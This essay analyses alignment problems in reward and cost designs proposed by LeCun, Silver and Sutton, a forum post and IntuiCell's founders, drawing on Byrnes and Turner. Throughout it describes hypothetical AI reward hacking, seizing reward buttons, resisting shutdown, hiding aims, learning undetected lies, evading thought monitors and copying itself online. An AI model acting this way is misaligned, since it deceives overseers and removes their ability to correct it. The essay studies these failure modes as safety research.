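In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2023) collects LeCun's statements about the intrinsic cost. Its possible ingredients include pain, hunger, curiosity, human company, praise and the joy of nearby people. LeCun says the intrinsic cost must be immutable to prevent a drift towards bad behaviour.

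Training can't rewrite a fixed cost, but it may change what the cost responds to. The cost scores a description of the world produced by other modules, and those modules may keep learning. Suppose engineers make the cost fall when feature 12 of the description is high, because feature 12 tracks smiling faces. If later training makes feature 12 track pictures of faces too, the cost will also fall when the system looks at posters of faces. In the paper's design, a module called the configurator can also adjust the cost for different tasks, and in 2022 Meta AI had not yet defined how to train that module.

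V-JEPA 2, a world model that LeCun and colleagues at Meta released in 2025, used a much simpler cost to control robot arms. The cost was the difference between the predicted scene and a picture of the goal. A person supplied the picture and so chose the outcome for each task.

### Hunger, pain and kindness

Byrnes objects to the drives of hunger, pain and curiosity because of instrumental convergence, the tendency of very different goals to require the same means, such as staying in operation and gaining resources. A robot with a penalty for low battery has a reason to make sure nobody can stop it recharging. A penalty for damage gives it a reason to gain power over people who might damage it, and curiosity gives it a reason to escape people who offer it nothing new. He argues that removing these drives wouldn't be enough. Curiosity may be essential for learning, and even a useful goal such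 as designing a better solar cell creates the same incentives.

People also feel hunger and pain, yet many are good colleagues. Byrnes replies that most people have separate drives towards kindness and fairness, and that kind treatment doesn't give a sociopath those drives. A machine would need them built in.

LeCun's social ingredients might do this, but his paper describes them in only a few phrases, so Byrnes guesses how they would work. In Byrnes's version, people watch video from the robot and rate each frame from 1 to 10 for interaction with humans, human company, joy, praise and pain. A network learns to predict a weighted average of the ratings, and engineers then freeze the network and use it as part of the intrinsic cost.

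A simplified score adds the first four ratings and subtracts the rating for pain. A family dinner might get 8 for interaction, 10 for company, 7 for joy, 2 for praise and 1 for pain, for a total of 26. Byrnes imagines a robot that straps people to beds and keeps them on heroin, so that they deliriously thank it. This gets 10 on each of the first four ratings and 0 for pain, for a total of 40. He thinks some failure of this general kind is likely, though this particular one isn't certain because the robot might never come to want it.

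Planning makes such errors more dangerous because a search for low-cost plans favors those whose cost the critic underestimates. Suppose a critic judges 999 plans almost correctly but mistakenly gives one harmful plan the lowest cost. An agent that chose at random would pick the harmful plan once in 1,000 times on average, but an agent that looks for the lowest cost would pick it every time.

The frozen network has the same weakness. In another of Byrnes's examples, films of happy people trigger the network, so the robot starts making its own films. It adjusts the picture until strange textures produce an abnormally high score. This would be a minor problem until someone tried to switch the film off, which the robot would have a reason to prevent.

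Meta AI also lists the violation of hard-coded rules as a cost. An agent can therefore break a rule when the gain outweighs that cost, much as the *Seaquest* agent seemed to trade lives for points.

Byrnes calls this an open technical problem and thinks LeCun is well qualified to work on it. One reply, *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, suggests changes to the architecture that might meet Byrnes's objections.

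### Rewards assembled from measurements

In their 2025 book chapter *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, David Silver and Richard Sutton keep the word "reward" but change where rewards come from. They predict that agents will become superhuman by learning mostly from their own experience, with rewards based on measurable quantities such as exam results, profits, heart rate and energy use. Byrnes (2025) quotes and criticises their plan in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*.

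Silver and Sutton accept that an agent with one fixed measurement as its goal would be hard to steer. They propose a neural network that selects and combines measurements into a goal to suit each request. For "improve my fitness", it might combine heart rate, sleep and steps. The user then reports how satisfied they are, and this feedback trains the network to adjust the combination.

A small example shows the weakness. The reward starts as one point for every thousand steps and one for every hour of sleep that the user's equipment records. After complaints about false step counts, the network stops counting steps.

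| What the agent does | Steps recorded | Hours of sleep recorded | Reward at first | Reward without steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encourages walks and an early night | 8,000 | 8 | 16 | 8 |
| Attaches the step tracker to a paint shaker | 100,000 | 8 | 108 | 8 |
| Drugs the user | 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Both tricks come from Byrnes, and the numbers are only illustrative. The feedback removes the paint shaker's advantage and leaves drugging the user as the best policy.

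More feedback could presumably deal with that too. Silver made a similar point on a podcast when discussing the example of an agent that covers the world in paperclips. If the agent's overall goal were human well-being, he said, it would change course as soon as people showed distress. He added that he didn't claim to have the answers and that the idea needed an enormous amount of research.

Byrnes replies that feedback and signs of distress are measurements too. An agent could improve these measurements by forcing people to give good ratings, or by altering people so that they showed less distress. He pictures the possible combinations as a space with 100 dimensions. If every combination leads to dangerous behaviour, a better way of choosing among them doesn't help.

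A combination that a powerful agent could exploit may be safe in an agent that can do very little, and Byrnes accepts that trial and error works well for now. When a boat in a racing game collects points by circling on fire, its programmers can change the reward and train it again. He expects this to fail once an agent can foresee the correction and plan around it, for example by hiding its aims until nobody can switch it off. Until then, developers could see impressive and profitable results.

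A reward that covered only the next hour would weaken the incentive to take control. But it would also discourage long-term planning, which was one of the main attractions of Silver and Sutton's proposal.

### Predicting which action people will judge best

A 2026 post on an online forum proposes an agent that does not use reward. The agent starts as a model trained to predict text and answer questions. At each step, software describes the current situation and the operator's values to the model, asks which action is best, and carries out the answer. The training answers reflect human judgement, so the author expects the model to predict which action people will consider best in hindsight.

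The case for a purely predictive system is that supervised learning only adjusts the model to fit the data, so it gives the model no direct incentive to change the world to make its predictions come true. In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues made a similar argument for a "Scientist AI" that explains the world and answers questions without pursuing goals.

Byrnes thinks a language model's kindness is real but limited evidence for this view, because the model learns most of its habits from human writing. A planning agent trained mainly by reward would not learn its habits this way.

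The proposal includes a test for whether a model only predicts. A person about to put a playing card on the table asks the model whether it will be a heart. If the model says yes, the person will choose the queen of hearts. If it says no, the person will draw a card at random. "Yes" is certain to be right, while "no" is right 75% of the time (the proposal mistakenly gives 25%). A model that steers events towards its own success should therefore say yes. The author expects a pure predictor to say no, because a random card is probably not a heart.

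However, a pure predictor's answer depends on what it expects itself to say. If it will say yes with probability p, the chance of a heart is

p + (1 − p)/4

This exceeds one half whenever p exceeds one third. A predictor that considers its two answers equally likely should put the chance of a heart at 62.5% and say yes. The test could therefore misclassify a pure predictor as an agent.

The same circularity could do harm outside a card game. A model might have to choose between an action that is good for the operator and one that is bad but convinces the operator that it was right. Whichever one the model chooses, the operator will later call it the best. The author would deal with this by training the model on examples such as text games that it can win either honestly or by exploiting a bug, with only the honest moves marked as best.

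Later examples would come from the agent's own experience. A jury of several earlier versions of the model, perhaps with a human member, would vet every example, and approval would have to be unanimous or nearly unanimous. The jury is meant to stop errors from building up as each version helps to train the next.

A jury gives the most protection when its members make different mistakes. If five jurors each miss 10% of harmful examples and their mistakes are independent, all five will miss about one harmful example in 100,000. If they share blind spots, as versions of one model may well do, all five could miss the same 10%.

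The proposal still ranks outcomes, because it defines the best action as the one with the highest expected value of "what we want to achieve". A model that answers well has to compare outcomes by that measure. The jury's standards also shape what the model does, and when the jury filters the model's own actions, its standards act as a reward, as in fine-tuning on curated data.

The design also still relies on a measured proxy, people's later opinion. The author thinks that the gap between what people will approve of and what is best is small, and that relying on their later opinion is no less safe than letting people decide without AI. The second claim is doubtful if the AI's actions can change that opinion. An auditor who searched this system for a reward function would find none, and might never examine the instructions given to the jury.

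The author doesn't claim that the method is completely safe. The method also depends on two abilities that the author describes as publicly unsolved: learning continually from experience, and focusing training on a single question before answering it.

### Keeping the sensors quiet

A fourth design has no central score. In *A Foundational Theory for Decentralized Sensory Learning*, Mårtensson, Enander and colleagues (2025) treat sensory signals as problems that each cell adapts to reduce. A cell that can't solve a problem passes it on to other cells. The network doesn't need to compute a global error, but they still write that low sensory activity can be "the complete reward signal".

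In one of their examples, a barrier of potentially harmful chemical separates an amoeba from food. The chemical stops the amoeba at first, but its internal hunger signal eventually outweighs the aversion and it crosses. The next time it meets the same barrier, it crosses much faster.

Each sensor has a set point, the level at which there is no problem, as a thermostat has a target temperature. With a set point of 20 degrees, readings of 15 and 25 are both problems of size 5. That size sets the problem's priority, much as a salience signal would, and doesn't show whether the room is too hot or too cold. But the network always acts to make the problem smaller, so a small problem counts as better than a large one. In effect, it has a reward of

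r = −|reading − set point|

The choice of sensors and set points therefore decides which outcomes the network favours. Evolution chose these for animals, but a designer has to choose them for a machine. Mårtensson and colleagues treat signals of the same size as equally urgent, whatever their source, so the signals share a common scale, as the different events in a single reward do. A delivery robot with a battery problem of size 5 and a temperature problem of size 3 would deal with the battery first. If it had no sensor for frightened pedestrians, it would not take their fear into account.

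Such a robot could also quiet a sensor by covering or disconnecting it. Mårtensson and colleagues state that a cell must not discard a problem until something has resolved it, and they argue that evolution would eliminate organisms that broke this rule. A newly built robot has no such history, so its designers would have to enforce the rule, and the theory doesn't explain how.

The evidence for the theory is mainly biological examples that fit it, and Mårtensson and colleagues acknowledge that their claims are hard to prove. All four founded IntuiCell, which develops AI based on neuroscience. They predict that in a well-adapted animal, sensors with high thresholds will be less active than those with low thresholds, and recordings from muscle support this. But almost any theory would imply the same, since a sensor that needs a stronger stimulus should fire less often.

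They also suggest that the reward signals neuroscientists record are by-products of solving problems elsewhere in the network. This would make the signals harder to audit in a machine built the same way. A critic can examine LeCun's intrinsic cost because it is a single module, but an auditor of this machine would have to work out what thousands of sensors jointly favour.

### Would an agent seize the signal?

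A common fear is that a capable agent will seize the button, sensor or program that produces its reward. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that this is unlikely without some specific reason, because reward strengthens the computations that led to it and doesn't necessarily make the agent care about reward.

Suppose a person rewards a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The reward strengthens the robot's habits of noticing rubbish, picking it up and dropping it in the bin. The robot may later work out what the button does, but its training has never reinforced pressing it. If the robot has come to value clearing rubbish, it has a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing the button could change the robot so that it no longer cleared rubbish.

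Turner answers the objection that training selects for agents that collect a lot of reward by arguing that it selects equally for anything that always goes with reward. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training favours reaching red objects as strongly as collecting reward. He adds that evolution selected for genetic success without producing animals that aim at it.

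Simple learners fit this argument. In the actor's equation from the first section, only recent actions gain or lose preference, so pressing the button isn't reinforced if the agent has never pressed it. An agent that pressed it by accident would become more likely to press it again. Turner would therefore keep the button out of reach until the agent could foresee the effect of pressing it. He also expects intelligent agents to develop some weaker interest in reward, as some people do.

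In September 2023 Turner added a note that the essay addresses model-free policy-gradient methods, such as PPO and REINFORCE. These include common ways of training language models, but they leave out agents that choose actions by predicting the consequences. Such a planner can value an action that it has never tried. If clearing rubbish earns 1 per step, pressing the button earns 10 and the discount factor is 0.9, doing each forever is worth

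1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 and 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100

A planner that predicts these totals correctly and picks the larger one will seize the button at its first opportunity.

Many planners judge plans with a learned value function rather than by predicting reward directly, and that function can disagree with the reward. Byrnes gives the example of people who refuse an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicts, even though the brain's reward system would respond strongly to it. Some alcoholics take disulfiram, a medicine that discourages drinking, and he compares this to editing their own reward function.

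Refusing the drug is good for the person, but a programmer in the reward system's position would worry, because the learner has overruled the signal meant to guide it. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner contributed to the essay, points out that even an AI with no interest in reward might seize the reward button to stop people from changing its values.

An agent with LeCun's fixed cost function can use it to score imagined futures. Rewriting the function would itself do little to improve a plan's score, because the existing function does the scoring. Feeding it false inputs could improve the score a lot, since a faked reading may score as well as a real one, and making the code immutable doesn't protect the sensors.

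In August 2026 METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported that OpenAI agents in one test seemed to be driven mainly by how they would be scored. This is evidence, but not proof, that agents can come to care about the scoring itself.

### Rewards that see only behaviour

In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes (2025) argues more broadly against rewards that depend only on an agent's outward behaviour and the state of the world. He calls these rewards "behaviorist" and thinks almost every reward in the research literature is of this kind. Under such a reward, a penalty for lying is indistinguishable from a penalty for getting caught.

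Suppose an undetected lie earns 1, a detected lie earns −10 and honesty earns 0. If overseers catch half of all careless lies, a careless lie earns an average of

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−10) = −4.5

If they catch only 1% of careful lies, a careful lie earns

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−10) = +0.89

Training will then discourage careless lies and encourage careful ones. Better detection helps, because careful lies no longer earn reward on average once overseers catch more than one in eleven. But Byrnes expects any such reward to miss sufficiently sneaky behaviour. The agent would learn that breaking rules is fine when nobody notices, and might eventually secretly copy itself onto the internet to gather money and power.

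This objection applies to Silver and Sutton's measurements and to LeCun's social ingredients as Byrnes interprets them. It also applies to the forum proposal, because people can't condemn in hindsight what they never discover.

Byrnes's alternative is a reward that depends partly on what the agent is thinking. It would use interpretability, the study of what a network's internal activity represents. He believes human social instincts use a rudimentary form of it. For example, a person who realises that a confusing remark an hour ago was a compliment feels rewarded at once, although nothing outside has changed. People also get a faint reward from imagining that someone they admire approves of them, which he identifies with pride. This kind of reward could encourage good behaviour even when nobody is watching. Byrnes says he would refuse to destroy a planet of distant, peaceful aliens to get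 his spouse a bubble tea, even if nobody would ever know.

A reward that responds to thoughts can also keep people avoiding a threat they can't see. Evolution could produce a detector for a big spider in view, but not for one that a person only knows is nearby. If only visible spiders felt bad, people could feel better by closing their eyes. Byrnes suggests that the brain extends the negative reward to thoughts of the spider, so the person keeps avoiding it.

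A reward isn't safe just because it has access to the agent's thoughts. Byrnes counts curiosity as a reward of this type because it depends on the agent's predictions, yet a curious agent can get stuck watching random noise on a television. He also suggests that some people may get small doses of approval from an imagined audience 10,000 times a day. A learner with that much control over its reward could misuse it, and an agent trained against a detector of bad thoughts might learn to think in ways the detector misses.

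Byrnes also proposes scoring plans by more than their final results. A plan that takes power from people and returns it later may end in an acceptable state, but it fails a requirement that people stay in control throughout. He suggests an agent could weigh how well each plan fits this requirement against how well it achieves the task.

He has no finished design, but he thinks a suitable reward function probably exists, because people can be both capable and kind. He therefore wants a research field devoted to reward functions, whereas the forum proposal would eliminate them. Turner would ask what kind of thinking each reward reinforces instead of looking for a reward that is safe to maximise.

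Both approaches raise the question of when to stop training. Byrnes argues that if training continues too long, the agent's desires fit the reward so closely that they include the reward's mistakes. Stopping earlier might preserve better desires, but they would depend on the order of the agent's early experiences and might not extend sensibly to new situations. He doesn't have a solution to this problem.
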